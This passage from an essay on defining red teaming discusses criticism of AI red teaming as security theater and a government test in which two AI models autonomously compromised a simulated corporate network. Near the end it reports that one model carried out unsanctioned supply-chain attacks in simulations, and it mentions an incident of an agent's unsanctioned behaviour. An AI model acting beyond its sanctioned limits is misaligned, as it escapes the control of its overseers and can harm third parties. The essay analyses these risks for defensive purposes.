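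All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The paper warns that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. It does not dismiss the exercises themselves, since each revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

The lack of a cancelled release is weaker evidence of theatre than it sounds, because a developer can repair a serious fault and then reasonably release the model. The paper also relied on public reports about six cases, and companies may do more in private. But developers often described their repairs in too little detail for outsiders to judge whether the repairs had dealt with the risks. This lack of detail supports the complaint about reporting better than it supports any conclusion about the models' safety.

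The complaint was still current a year later. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, lists unresolved problems including unclear procedures and limited cooperation between testers, specialists and users. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who do red teaming at Microsoft, acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts are effective.

This criticism is also a problem for people who want red teaming to cover more. If the term includes a debate about whether to build a chatbot, a public event and a month-long intrusion, customers learn even less from a company's claim to have "red-teamed" its product. A company that does several of these things could give each its own name. The cybersecurity approach addresses more of the criticism, since it requires a stated attacker, agreed rules and a plan for disclosure. This is partly because Sinha,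 Michael Feffer and Hoda Heidari worked on both papers.

### An AI attacker and an undefended network

The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in a government test that November. The institute had not planted a way into this network, though it had planted one in an easier network that an AI model first defeated in April.

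The security firm SpecterOps helped build the test network, Zero Energy, and the NCSC reviewed its design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on the network, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

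The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding to the attacks. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The models had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

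| Element of the Committee's definition | What happened in the test | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A group of people | People prepared the test, but models carried out the attack | Partly |
| Authorised and organised | The institute built the network for this purpose | Yes |
| Emulates a potential adversary's capabilities | An attacker with an unrestricted model might have similar abilities | Partly |
| Targets an enterprise's security posture | The target was a simulated network with controls but no real users or security staff | Partly |
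| Demonstrates the effects of successful attacks | The models compromised the network, but there was no business to disrupt | Partly |
| Shows what works for the defenders | Nobody was defending | No |
| Takes place in an operational environment | The network was a simulation | No |
| Aims to improve the enterprise's cybersecurity | The institute wanted to measure the models | No |

The difference in the last row explains most of the others. Brannock hired attackers of known ability to learn about its network, whereas the institute wanted to learn how skilled the models were at attacking, so it used a network it knew well. Defenders would have made the attack more realistic, but differences in their alertness would have made it harder to compare models. The institute's test was a sensible way to measure a model's skill, but calling it a red-team exercise would suggest that it had measured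 somebody's defences.

The result does not show that either model could avoid a competent analyst. It may also understate the models' abilities, because the institute treats it as a minimum. The next version of the test will separately examine two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, which should show how much the configuration error helped.

### Must a red team be people?

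The Committee's wording requires a red team to be made up of people, so a model that attacks a network counts as one of the team's tools. Team and tool were easy to tell apart when the tool was a scanner. But the two Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen before on its simulated networks. Skill is no longer a good reason to require people, at least for the technical part of an intrusion.

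Responsibility is a better reason. Brannock's rules of engagement put the dispatch system off limits, and a consultant who ignored them could lose her job or face prosecution, neither of which can happen to a model. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through its suppliers, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The institute has also published an incident report about an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber test.

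A company that uses such a model therefore has to enforce the limits technically as well as write them down. The institute kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy test. That is harder on a working network like Brannock's, where the computers need the internet for business.

Sinha and colleagues observe that when AI is misaligned, the software is the adversary, and they compare this threat to the one from a company's employees. They wrote in 2025 that such systems seemed to pose very little risk at the time. The institute's September finding also came from simulations, but it is a good reason for a red team to write a threat model for its own tools.

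But if criminals use capable models, a red team that works entirely by hand will no longer emulate their capabilities. AI could also carry out the technical part of an attack for a few hundred dollars, so Brannock could afford to repeat it every month instead of once a year, though it would still have to pay people to supervise.

Those people would still be a red team in the Committee's sense, even if the model did nearly all of the breaking in. They would choose the adversary, sign the rules, and watch the attack with a reliable way to stop it. Afterwards, they would help the analyst who had missed an alert work out why.
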